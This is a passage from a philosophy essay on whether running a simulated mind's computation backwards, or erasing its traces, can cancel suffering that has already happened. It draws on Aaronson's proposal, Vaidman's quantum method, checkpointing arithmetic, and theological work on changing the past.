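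Many functionalists define pain by its causes, such as injury, and its effects, such as groaning and pulling away. Suppose that in the forward run, the simulated person touches a hot plate and snatches their hand back. In the backward run, the hand returns to the plate, the pain stops and the hand moves away unhurt. If causes come before their effects, the pain no longer causes the withdrawal. The two programs also follow different rules, since the forward program computes how a brain in a given state will respond, while the inverse program computes which earlier state would have led to the given one.

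This difference affects whether the simulated person can respond to anything, a condition Corbin mentioned but passed over. If the operator adds a painkiller to the simulation during the forward run, the person feels better. If the operator adds it during the backward run, nobody in the simulation responds to it. The machine instead computes an earlier state that would have led to a person with that drug in their blood, and that state may make no biological sense. Someone who thinks pain consists in causal transitions of the normal kind therefore has a good reason to deny that the backward run involves pain.

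But the answer then depends on how the machine reverses its steps. Bennett's 1973 machine uses its recorded history to undo each step, while the proposed Feistel-like simulator recomputes the value F. If F represents how neurons respond to their inputs, the simulator calculates that response in the normal direction at every backward step, although it uses the result only to cancel the earlier one. If the pain lies in those calculations, it occurs in both the forward and backward runs.

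Price's view of causation would also remove the difference. As Mazzola explains, Price thinks we distinguish causes from effects because we are agents who do one thing to bring about another. The forward program and its inverse link the same pairs of states. If there is no objective fact about which state in each pair is the cause, causal transitions give no reason to treat the two runs differently.

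### Adding up the ten minutes

These are the totals if the forward run hurts for ten minutes and the machine runs backward at the same speed.

| What the pain depends on | Forward run | Backward run | Total pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary states | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Neighbouring states, in either direction | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| States in their original direction | 10 minutes | none, or something unfamiliar | 10 minutes, plus anything unfamiliar |
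| Normal causal transitions, undone from a history | 10 minutes | none | 10 minutes |
| Normal causal transitions, recomputed at each step | 10 minutes | up to 10 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |

An operator who thinks the backward run is equally likely to hurt as much as the forward run or not at all should expect 15 minutes of pain in total from uncomputing the simulation, compared with 10 from switching it off at minute ten.

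The backward run doesn't count as negative suffering on any of these views, so it can't bring the total to zero. An inverse program cancels changes in the memory, but suffering adds up over time, like the distance someone drives. A driver who goes 10 kilometres from home and reverses all the way back has driven 20 kilometres, or 10 if reversing doesn't count.

To make up for the pain, the backward run would have to contain something good. But it goes through the same states as the forward run, and the simulated person is in pain in all of them. They don't feel relief as the pain fades, because they don't remember the worse pain of the states the machine has just left. If reversal produces some unfamiliar experience, nothing suggests that it would be pleasant, or pleasant enough to balance the pain.

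Counting the backward run as negative suffering would also have absurd results. Suppose an operator loads s_N directly into a new machine and runs only the inverse program. If agony in reverse counted as minus ten minutes of pain, the operator would benefit someone by simulating agony. By the same rule, running a happy life in reverse would do harm. Corbin was right at least that un-experiencing something pleasant would not be "un-fun".

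Someone who accepts that the backward run contains the same experience could still refuse to count it twice. Resuna, a commenter on Aaronson's talk, asked whether running a brain simulation N times from the same starting state means that the same consciousness died N times. It is more plausible that each run harms someone, just as it is worse for two people to have the same toothache than for one person to have it. If identical runs shared a single experience, the total for the ten-minute case would stay at 10 minutes, but an operator could also repeat the agony for a thousand years after the first run without making anything worse. Changing one small detail that the person noticed would then make the next run count in full.

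Finney described a related idea from another mailing list, which treats each person's present experience as a random draw from all the moments that any observer has. Moments that a computer runs more often would then be more likely, so you should suspect that you are on a Brownian computer, reading and un-reading the same message several times. Wei Dai, who ran the list, suggested that moments on larger computers should also have more weight, since one large computer can amount to several small ones running in parallel. Applied to suffering, this would make the same simulation more painful on larger hardware, but a rule for estimating which moment you are experiencing doesn't necessarily measure how much pain there is.

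### When saving memory multiplies the pain

The twenty-minute total applies to a machine with enough memory to run the simulation forward once and backward once. Checkpoint methods save memory by running segments forward and backward repeatedly, which multiplies the harm if every pass involves suffering.

The table shows the total for a ten-minute simulation divided into 1,024 segments, using the operation counts for methods that leave the final state in memory.

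| Checkpoints held at once | Pain if only forward passes count | Pain if both directions count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 63 | 39 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 16 | 2.7 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 11 | 9.6 hours | 19.2 hours |

Reducing the checkpoints from 1,024 to 11 makes the total about 29 times larger. Someone who counts only forward passes can't ignore the clean-up stage, because removing a checkpoint requires another forward pass. That is why the first row already shows 20 minutes instead of 10.

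The total also depends on when the pain occurs. With 11 checkpoints, the machine runs the first 0.6-second segment forward 1,024 times, so a pain confined to that segment would add up to about ten minutes. The same pain in the last segment, which the machine processes once, would last 0.6 seconds.

The drifting Brownian computer raises a similar problem because it takes 21 steps for each step of progress. Ten minutes of progress contain 210 minutes of pain if pain depends on momentary states and every visit to a state counts. If an experience needs a longer stretch of states, the repeated fragments may be too short to add any pain.

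### The Vaidman brain

Quantum mechanics makes it possible to learn a simulated person's answer while hardly running the simulation. Aaronson bases this on a thought experiment, named after the physicist Lev Vaidman, about a package that may contain a bomb. Querying the package directly would set off any bomb inside, so the experimenter queries it many times, each time with only a small amplitude ε.

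In the version with a brain, "yes" plays the part of the bomb. Suppose the question is "Does it hurt?" and ε is 0.001. A control qubit starts at 0, and the machine repeats these steps:

1. It rotates the control qubit slightly, moving an amplitude of about 0.001 from 0 to 1.
2. If the control is 1, it runs the simulation, records a yes as 1 or a no as 0 in an answer bit, and uncomputes the person. If the control is 0, the answer bit stays at 0.
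3. It measures the answer bit.

If the person would say no, the answer bit is 0 whether or not the simulation ran. Nothing disturbs the control qubit, so its small rotations add up. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of finding it at 1 is 71 per cent, and after 1,571 rounds it is almost certain to be found there.

If the person would say yes, measuring the answer bit reveals whether the simulation ran. Each measurement has a one-in-a-million chance (ε²) of finding a yes. Otherwise it returns the control qubit to 0, so the rotations never build up. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of finding that the simulation ran is about one in a thousand. The operator nearly always ends with the control qubit at 0 and infers that the person would have said yes, although every measurement found that the simulation had not run.

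Aaronson asks whether the person was conscious only in the small part of the quantum state where the simulation happened, or the whole system was. If each run lasts ten minutes and we multiply the pain by its probability, the expected total is 0.6 seconds. If each run counts fully whatever its amplitude, the 1,000 episodes add up to almost a week of pain. Reducing ε to 0.0001 would cut the expected pain to 0.06 seconds but raise the unweighted total to about ten weeks. Counting the backward runs as well would double all these figures.

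It is hard to accept that amplitude is irrelevant, because then the Boltzmann brains in empty space would already be suffering every possible pain, and nothing an operator did could noticeably increase the total. Weighting suffering by squared amplitude avoids this problem and agrees with how people treat ordinary risks. In a many-worlds theory, though, defenders of this weighting have to explain why someone's agony should matter less because their branch has a small amplitude.

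Stephen, another commenter on the talk, suggested using Vaidman's method to find out whether a plan would make people miserable. You could simulate the plan and everyone it affects, but if the simulation was detailed enough to be reliable, the simulated people might suffer just as real people would. With Vaidman's method, you could learn of the harm with almost no chance of causing it.

This works only if "yes" means that people would suffer. When the answer is no, the amplitude for running the simulation keeps growing, and over 1,000 rounds the squared amplitudes add up to about 273 full runs. This does no harm if the simulated people are content. But if the operator asked "Are they content?" instead, a miserable population would go through those 273 runs. Even with the right question, people whose suffering was just too mild to produce a yes would go through it with the same total weight.

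Aaronson liked the proposal but asked whether an ethics board should decide how small ε has to be, since making it smaller takes more computing. He also asked whether, if ε is one in a billion, it is still wrong to run a simulation in which ten billion people might suffer. The expected number of victims would be ten. If amplitude turned out not to matter, the victims would be "reliving their suffering 1/ε times", which would be far worse than a single ordinary run.

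Aaronson then wondered whether a classical program could do better. It might detect signs of suffering and "zombify" anyone who showed them, removing the experience but not changing the behavior, so that the simulation stayed accurate. But if a few extra lines of code could do that, he asked, how confident should we be that there was any suffering before someone added them? He offered these questions as one way to reach his view of consciousness. A functionalist can answer that no such code exists. If suffering consists in running a certain pattern of computation, the program can remove the suffering only by changing the pattern, and the simulation may then no longer predict what the real people would do.

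## Whether erasure can cancel a harm that occurred

An operator who has simulated ten minutes of agony may regret it and want to put it right. Running the program backwards can't balance the pain with something good, because the backward run goes through the same painful states. According to the cancellation claim, however, perfect uncomputation removes the agony from the past, so that when the reversal ends at minute 20, nobody has ever suffered.

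### The argument against cancellation

A short argument seems to rule this out:

1. The simulated person was in pain at minute five.
2. If someone is in pain at a certain time, then at every later time it is true that they were in pain at that time.
3. So at minute 20, whatever the operator has done since, it is true that the simulated person was in pain at minute five.

"She is in pain" is true at minute five and may be false at minute 20, because it describes the moment when someone says it. "She was in pain at minute five" describes the same moment whenever someone says it. Uncomputation restores the memory's original contents at minute 20, but it doesn't change what happened at minute five, just as shutting a door doesn't change the fact that it was open.

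Another reason to doubt cancellation is that everything the operator does in the backward run happens between minute 10 and minute 20. Even if the past could change, a defender of cancellation would still have to explain why running a program in reverse would change it.

Woleński argues in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?* that we lack justification for claiming that every past state of affairs is determined. The argument above doesn't depend on that claim, or on the past being necessary. Even if the operator started the program on a whim and the pain might easily not have happened, it is still true that the pain happened.

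Affecting the past is different from changing it. In *The Promise of a New Past*, Lebens and Goldschmidt (2017) discuss an ancient Jewish rule that a traveller who hears screaming from the town must not pray that it isn't coming from his own household, because whatever has happened has already happened. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected in 1964 that such a prayer could make sense, because a God who foresaw it could have protected the household in advance. The past would then have been different if the traveller had not prayed, but it would never have changed. Dummett thought that actually changing the past was self-contradictory.

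If a later decision could affect the past in this way, the operator's choice at minute 10 might explain why there was never any pain at minute 5. That would be a version of the no-experience claim. The cancellation claim instead requires that there was pain at minute 5 and that this later stopped being true.

One can resist the argument by denying that there was any pain, by claiming that truths about the past stop being true when their traces disappear, or by claiming that the past itself can change.

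### Denying the pain

Aaronson introduced the word "untorture" while answering an objection to his own proposal. The objection was that if reversible systems aren't conscious, it seems permissible to kill or torture a machine that behaves exactly like a human being and eloquently pleads for its life. He replied by asking what it would mean to kill such a machine, since an operator could restore a classical program from a backup. The operator could even rewind the program, which would erase the memory of any torture and also "uncompute" the torture itself.

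This reply combines two defences. The first is that there was never any torture, because consciousness requires irreversible decoherence. If so, the simulated person was not in pain at minute five, and the argument against cancellation doesn't apply. The second is that the operator can undo the torture. This assumes that the torture happened, so the argument applies in full. An operator who is unsure whether reversible systems are conscious therefore can't rely on rewinding as a safeguard, because it comes too late if they are conscious and has nothing to undo if they aren't.

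At the talk, some audience members discussed whether destroying all records of an atrocity such as the Holocaust, everywhere in the physical world, would cause it "never to have happened". Many seemed surprised that Aaronson was willing to accept this. He tried to explain that it would require far more than people ordinarily mean by destroying records. Even if someone burned the books, destroyed the museum collections and silenced the witnesses, the exact arrangement of the air and soil, and the light travelling away from the Earth, would still hold traces of what happened. Removing those traces too would mean running the history of the Earth and its surroundings backwards. He said that we have no experience of events "unhappening" in this way, except in certain quantum interference experiments, but that people could be forgiven for wishing it were possible in this case.

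Such a reversal would also undo the lives of everyone born since. If history then ran forward again from the same physical state under the same laws, the same crimes would happen, unless whoever reversed it also changed something.

Under Aaronson's proposal, if someone could reverse the Earth's history like this, the victims were never conscious. We know they were conscious, so either nobody could reverse it or the proposal is false. The example doesn't support the idea that a powerful enough being could cancel a real atrocity.

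Resuna, the commenter who had asked about repeated simulations, told him that the real world is already horrible because we exist only thanks to countless conscious beings that died horribly. Resuna wrote that arguing that terror and torture are real only if there is evidence of them is worse, and seemed "cowardly".

Aaronson thought this misunderstood him, and answered with an example in which a supernova destroys the Earth, leaving only debris and faint light, and no aliens ever find evidence that humans existed. In his view, aliens watching the explosion should still say of any inhabited planets nearby that "the universe knows" what happened there, because the light carries a permanent record, even if it is too faint for anyone to read. He therefore considered the inhabitants' joys and sufferings real. He made an exception only for cases like his double-slit example, where any surviving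 evidence would violate the laws of physics.

This answers the charge that he makes suffering depend on what people can find out. A murderer who burns the evidence doesn't make the murder any less real, because the smoke and heat still differ according to what happened. But when he says that we must count the events as real "because" the universe knows about them, it is unclear whether the record makes the suffering real or only shows that an irreversible process took place. If it only shows this, it is like a scar, which is evidence of a wound but isn't what makes the wound real. If the record makes the suffering real, then whether a pain at minute five is real depends on light that leaves the machine afterwards.

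Daniel Freeman, by contrast, could not see how the two simulated copies of himself in his example would experience their conversation differently from him, yet he thought that running a reversible simulation of torture would be no worse than writing down its initial conditions. These opinions are hard to combine. The initial state s₀ determines everything that would happen in the run, but nobody thinks that a page of numbers is having a conversation. If running the program gives the copies an experience of talking, it should also give a tortured copy an experience of pain, and running it would then involve a harm that writing down s₀ does not.

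### Letting the past fade with its traces

The argument that erasure cannot cancel a past pain relies on the principle that if an object has a property at time t, then at any later time it is true that it has that property at t. According to *Tense Logics and Determinism*, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz stated determinism as the same principle with "earlier" in place of "later".

Łukasiewicz rejected determinism. He thought that a statement about the future is true now only if present causes already settle the matter, and that otherwise the event is merely possible. At the end of his essay *On Determinism*, he applied the same view to the past. A past event would belong to reality only as long as it had effects. Once these ran out, we could say only that the event had been possible. He found this comforting, because everyone has moments of suffering and guilt that they would like to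 erase from existence as well as from memory, and he hoped that these would eventually pass out of the actual world.

Unitary evolution gives little support to this hope. If the universe as a whole never loses information, its present state is compatible with only one past, and a mind that knew that state and the laws of physics could work out from scattered heat and light that someone had a toothache centuries ago. Łukasiewicz's hope requires laws under which different pasts can lead to the same present, as different inputs to an AND gate can give the same output.

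Ordinary uncomputation would not meet Łukasiewicz's condition either, because someone with s₀, the program and a clock could still infer the pain. To meet it, the operator would need a run that leaves no trace, such as one controlled by an isolated qubit.

Even then, Łukasiewicz's view would not support the claim that erasure cancels the harm, because he held that an event whose effects have run out becomes possible, not false. At minute 20 there would be no fact about whether the simulated person had suffered, so the operator could not truthfully say that nobody had.

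In *The Reality of the Past* (1969), Dummett examined a related view, on which a statement about the past can be true only if there could be evidence for it now. He considered the objection that the truth of statements made at different times is linked. If "I am in pain" is true at minute 5, then "you were in pain 15 minutes ago" should be true at minute 20. But if no evidence has survived, the view implies that the later statement isn't true.

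Dummett didn't settle whether the view was right, but he saw how a defender might respond. We always speak from some moment in time. At minute five, we can say that the person is in pain and that it will later be true that they were. At minute 20, with the evidence gone, we can no longer say that the earlier statement was true. We never have to assert both things at the same moment, so we never have to contradict ourselves.

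This keeps the view consistent, but it means that nobody can report a cancellation. Saying at minute 20 that uncomputation had removed the person's pain would imply that there had been pain, and nobody can say that without the missing evidence. At minute 10, the operator can anticipate a time when nobody can truthfully assert that the person suffered. That would be a perfect cover-up, and it is hard to see how it would help the victim.

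This kind of view is also wrong about why pain matters. A patient who groans under midazolam and remembers nothing afterwards was badly off during the operation. If the surgeon's notes and every other trace of the groans were later destroyed, we could know less about the patient's pain, but that would not change how the operation had felt.

### Changing the past itself

Aristotle quotes the Athenian playwright Agathon, who wrote that the one power even God lacks is the power to make undone what has been done. Lebens and Goldschmidt disagree. They start from the writings of two nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbis. Rabbi Tzadok HaKohen thought that things exist only in God's mind, so if God forgets the sins of people who have repented, those sins will never have occurred. His teacher, Rabbi Mordechai Yosef Leiner, seems to have gone further and held that all evil would one day vanish from the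 past. On this reading, the biblical promise that God will wipe away our tears means that we will never have cried.

To make sense of this, they borrow the idea of hypertime from the philosopher Hud Hudson. Hypertime is a second dimension of time in which ordinary time can change. Suppose that the past is as real as the present, and that history is like a long strip of film. Cutting a scene takes time, but not any of the time shown on the film, so the cut happens in hypertime. Statements about what "was" the case describe the film as it is now, while statements about what "hyper-was" the case describe the film before the cut.

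| Stage in hypertime | What minute five contains | What one can truly say at minute 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | pain | She was in pain at minute five. |
| After the change | no pain | She was never in pain at minute five, though it hyper-was the case that she was. |

This is supposed to answer Dummett's charge of contradiction. Seacord and Hochstetter (2018), in comments on *The Promise of a New Past*, think the contradiction remains. God can remove an evil from our timeline only if it existed there, but once God has removed it, it never existed there. They argue that hypertime doesn't help, because the evil removed was in our timeline and not somewhere else.

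If hypertime makes sense at all, though, this objection seems to fail. When someone carries a chair out of a room, the chair was in the room and now isn't, and these facts don't conflict because they concern different times. In the same way, the timeline contained the evil at one stage of hypertime and not at the next. But the original problem then recurs in hypertime, because it will always be true that at the earlier stage the person was in pain at minute five.

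Lebens and Goldschmidt see this problem and ask whether an evil is any less bad for existing only in the hyper-past. Their first solution is an endless hierarchy, with a hyper-hypertime in which hypertime can change, and so on. God, acting outside all the levels, would remove the evil from every one. In his comments, Hudson asks when God would finish. Someone who switches a lamp on at 1:00, off at 1:30, on at 1:45, and so on, halving the interval each time, has finished by 2:00. The hierarchy has no equivalent of 2:00, because it already includes every time at every level. Lebens and Goldschmidt also worry that if God's timeless act removes an evil from all times, we should never notice the evil in the first place, and we plainly do.

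They prefer to say that the hyper-past doesn't exist, so after the change no painful event remains anywhere. The timeline keeps only the property of having once contained the event, which makes it true that the past has changed. Rabbi Leiner had compared Adam's sin to garlic peel, and they suggest that this property is the peel. Seacord and Hochstetter object that such a property seems to depend on the event. If it can exist without the event, the timeline might equally have the property of having once contained Abraham driving a red Lamborghini. They also point out that God would presumably remember making the change, and so would remember the evil.

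The preferred theory has to explain why an evil that God has deleted from the past, one that "hyper-was", is harmless when an ordinary past evil is not. In *Hyper-Past Evils*, Goldschmidt and Lebens (2020) answer that past horrors are bad because they are "still happening over there in the past", whereas a deleted evil isn't happening anywhere. This answer needs a past as real as the present. If only present things exist, as presentists think, deleting an evil would replace one property with another, which would make no such difference.

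But this seems to get wrong what is bad about pain. Pain at minute five occurs only then, so it doesn't go on hurting anyone at minute 20. It was bad because of how it felt to the person who had it. If that is right, a change that leaves it true that someone hyper-was in agony hasn't undone what was bad.

Goldschmidt and Lebens's use of hyper-past evils supports this complaint. They compare God to a proofreader who lets people write their own lives and then has them rewrite the bad passages. They say that evils that last only until the rewriting might be "worth the price for human freedom", but also that hyper-past evils are not bad. If they aren't bad at all, it's unclear why they need a benefit to justify them.

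R. T. Mullins, another commentator, argues that victims need healing and justice, and that deleting the parts of their lives in which they suffered gives them neither. Hudson raised a related problem in an online symposium on the paper organised by The APJ, a philosophy website. If God removed all the evil that the Athenian general Alcibiades did, and nothing of him was left, people could no longer use his name to say that he hyper-was guilty of anything, because the name would refer to nobody. Lebens replied that some of Alcibiades would probably remain, because his life was not entirely sinful. He added that if nothing remained, people could still describe a wrongdoer of that kind but could not refer to him directly.

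A simulated person might have existed only for the ten minutes and been in pain throughout. Deleting the pain would then delete their whole life, and nobody would remain who had been spared it.

Even if God could change the past, the operator could not do so by uncomputing. In Lebens and Goldschmidt's theory, God changes the past in hypertime, altering what minute five contains. The operator runs the simulation backward in ordinary time, which determines only what minutes 10 to 20 contain. The history of the experiment therefore still includes the agony, followed by the reversal.

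### Killing, torture and what one can reverse

Aaronson also claims more generally that "only for irreversible systems are there moral acts with irreversible consequences." He mentions killing and torture together, but the claim applies very differently to each.

He illustrates it with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether a device poisons a cat in a sealed box. He argues that the experiment involves no cruelty. To show that the cat was in a superposition of alive and dead, the experimenter must make the two alternatives interfere. This requires a transformation V that takes the dead cat to some state and a transformation W that takes the living cat to the same state. An experimenter who can perform both could also turn the dead cat into the living one by applying V and then W⁻¹, the inverse of W, so he asks in what sense the cat was ever dead.

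Steane draws a similar consequence from a specific transformation, which turns the state |dead⟩ into

(|alive⟩ − |dead⟩)/√2.

An experimenter who applied it to a dead cat and then looked would find a living cat half the time. If the cat was still dead, the experimenter could try again, and after ten attempts the chance of failure would be 1 in 1,024. He uses this to illustrate how hard such an apparatus would be to build.

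The argument about death is persuasive. Being dead is a lasting condition, and killing is so serious partly because that condition never ends. When doctors restart a patient's heart, we say they saved the patient's life, and we don't usually say the patient died and came back. If anyone could reverse every death as easily, killing would be more like putting someone to sleep without their consent.

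A program whose backup is never used has lost as much of its future as one with no backup. Being able to restore the program gives the operator a duty and a chance to repair the damage, but it doesn't help the victim until someone does so.

The argument doesn't extend to cruelty. If the poison made the cat choke for a minute before it died, bringing the cat back to life doesn't change the fact that it choked. Aaronson jokes that one could undo the transformation that killed a quantum program, then apply it and undo it again "for good measure". The extra round makes no difference if the killing is painless, but otherwise it makes the victim suffer a second time.

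A state is reversible if something can restore the state before it. By that definition, every consequence of torture that is a later state of the machine is reversible. The pain itself is an event, and it was already over when the reversal began. An operator can stop pain or prevent it from happening again, but can't return it to an earlier condition.

### Pain felt, lasting effects and a lost future

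A harm such as torture usually has several parts. The victim feels pain at the time, then suffers lasting effects such as injuries, nightmares or a fear of strangers. If the victim dies, they also lose the future they would otherwise have had. Suppose the simulated person had lived in the machine for years before s₀ and could go on living there. At minute 10, the operator could do any of the following.

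| What the operator does | Pain from the ten minutes | Lasting effects on the person | The person's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the person live on | stands | remain | kept |
| Deletes the person and all copies | stands | none, because nobody remains | lost |
| Restores s₀ from a checkpoint and lets the person live on | stands | removed | kept |
| Uncomputes back to s₀ and lets the person live on | stands, and the backward run may add more | removed | kept |
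| Uncomputes back to s₀ and never runs it again | stands, and the backward run may add more | none, because the person is no longer running | lost |

Uncomputation can prevent future suffering by removing the lasting effects of a harm, but it would not cancel the suffering that had already happened. If the torture left the simulated person terrified of the dark, uncomputation would remove both the terror and the memory of the torture. For a human victim, such effects can cause more suffering over a lifetime than the original injury, so removing them would be a real benefit.

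Restoring a checkpoint benefits the simulated person as much as uncomputation does, because the memory ends up with the same contents. It is also faster and avoids the risk that running the simulation backward will cause suffering. Uncomputation is better only at removing traces of the computation, which helps a quantum algorithm and may help an operator who wants to hide what happened.

With either method, the operator must also remove the cause of the pain before running the program again. A deterministic program that starts from s₀ with the same inputs will produce the same ten minutes, including the torture.

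Some effects lie outside the memory that the operator resets. If the person's simulated sister watched the suffering from another machine, she will still remember it. The operator will remember it too, and may have become more willing to cause it again. To remove these effects, the operator would have to reverse the sister's machine and, somehow, the operator's own brain.

Resetting would also erase any good that came of the ten minutes, in which the person may have forgiven an old enemy or worked out what they wanted from life. Lebens and Goldschmidt face the same problem on a larger scale, because a nurse can't have comforted the sick if nobody was ever ill. They suggest that God could let her tend a patient who cries without suffering, or could give her the kindness she would have developed. An operator might likewise edit the simulated person to keep what they had learned, but this would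 no longer be uncomputation, because the computer's memory would not return to s₀.

Reversing a run may do a new harm, and the longer the run, the greater that harm may be. Losing ten minutes of memory is minor, and people lose more than that to anaesthetics. But if the operator uncomputed thirty years, the child or young person who existed at the beginning would replace the adult who existed at the end. For that adult, the procedure would be much like death.

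### Making it up to the victim

At the end of his supernova reply, Aaronson offers a suggestion to anyone who still thinks someone suffered in the double-slit experiment. He says that if we knew enough to set up the experiment, we could make it up to the victims by simulating them again, this time "being resurrected and experiencing indescribable joy", and could do so in both slits for good measure.

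Giving the victims joy would compensate for their suffering but not cancel it, just as a train passenger who gets a refund for a delay has still arrived late. If the victims are owed joy, it is because their suffering still happened, since cancelling it would leave nothing to compensate for.

The suggestion makes sense only if simulations can be conscious. Under Aaronson's proposal, nobody in a perfectly reversible simulation feels joy or pain. But he offers the suggestion to people who believe there was suffering, and they should also believe the joy would be real.

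Anyone who thinks that uncomputation cancels experiences would have a problem with the joyful simulation. If the operator ran it inside the same interference experiment, the operator would have to erase its traces too, and by the same reasoning the joy would never have happened. The victims would gain nothing from it, though on that view they would never have suffered either.

It is less clear whether the joy would go to the victim. Suppose the operator uncomputes the torture and then starts a happy simulation from s₀. The person who enjoys it shares the victim's whole life up to s₀, but has no memory of the torture and doesn't continue from the victim's state at minute 10. If having the same earlier life is enough to make this person the victim, they can receive the compensation. But if being the same person requires an unbroken chain of mental states, the joy would go to someone very like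 the victim on another branch, because the victim's own chain stopped at minute 10 or ran backwards from there.

Mullins raises the same kind of worry about deleting parts of a person's history. He notes that many philosophers who think of people as a series of stages hold that each stage must cause the next in the right way. A large gap might break that connection, so that the person after the gap isn't the same as the person before it.

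The operator can avoid this uncertainty by skipping the reset and giving the joy to the person who exists at minute 10. That person remembers the pain, can say whether the compensation is enough, and can refuse it. They may also want something other than pleasure, such as an apology, an explanation or a promise that it won't happen again.

Even generous compensation might not make the torture permissible. Lebens and Goldschmidt quote Stephen Maitzen's argument that there is something wrong with letting a child suffer terribly so that someone else can benefit. He asks whether you would let this happen to a child you love. Compensating the victim is better than benefiting a stranger, but most people would also refuse to let someone torture their child for ten minutes in return for a very happy year, even if the child would remember only the year.

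The order of events also matters. In defending God against the charge of injustice, Lebens and Goldschmidt suggest that God might erase a sin only after the wrongdoer has sincerely repented, done everything reasonable to compensate the victims and asked for their forgiveness. An operator who uncomputes before doing these things makes that order impossible. The person restored to s₀ doesn't know that anything happened. If the operator tells them, they can accept an apology, but they would be forgiving something they knew about only from the person who did it.

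### Erasing an experience as a wrong in itself

Erasing a conscious being's experience may be wrong even if nothing about it was painful. Suppose the ten minutes were happy and the operator reversed them without discomfort. The simulated person would still have lost part of their life, including whatever they had thought, decided or come to care about, and someone else would have chosen this for them. We would object if a doctor, without asking, gave a patient a drug that erased the memory of a pleasant afternoon, even though the afternoon had still happened and the drug did no other damage.

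Reversing a painful run removes the only person who knew what it was like. At minute 10, a simulated person could, like a human victim, describe what was done to them, accuse the people responsible and ask for help. Ten minutes later, nobody in the machine could, and an operator who had also avoided leaving traces would have no reason to fear discovery. If others come to believe that uncomputation cancels suffering, operators will have a way to excuse the harm as well as hide it.

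Consent would remove part of the objection. A person in severe distress might reasonably ask the operator to return them to s₀, as some patients might choose to forget a trauma. The operator should explain that this would remove the memory but the pain would still have happened, and that the backward run might hurt. Restoring s₀ from a checkpoint would give them the same relief without that risk.

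Consent before the run is less reliable. Someone might agree at s₀ to ten minutes of pain on the understanding that the operator would then reverse the run. By minute five they might beg the operator to stop, and by minute ten they might want to keep their memory of what was done to them. Reversing the run anyway would erase both objections and return the person to the state in which they had agreed.
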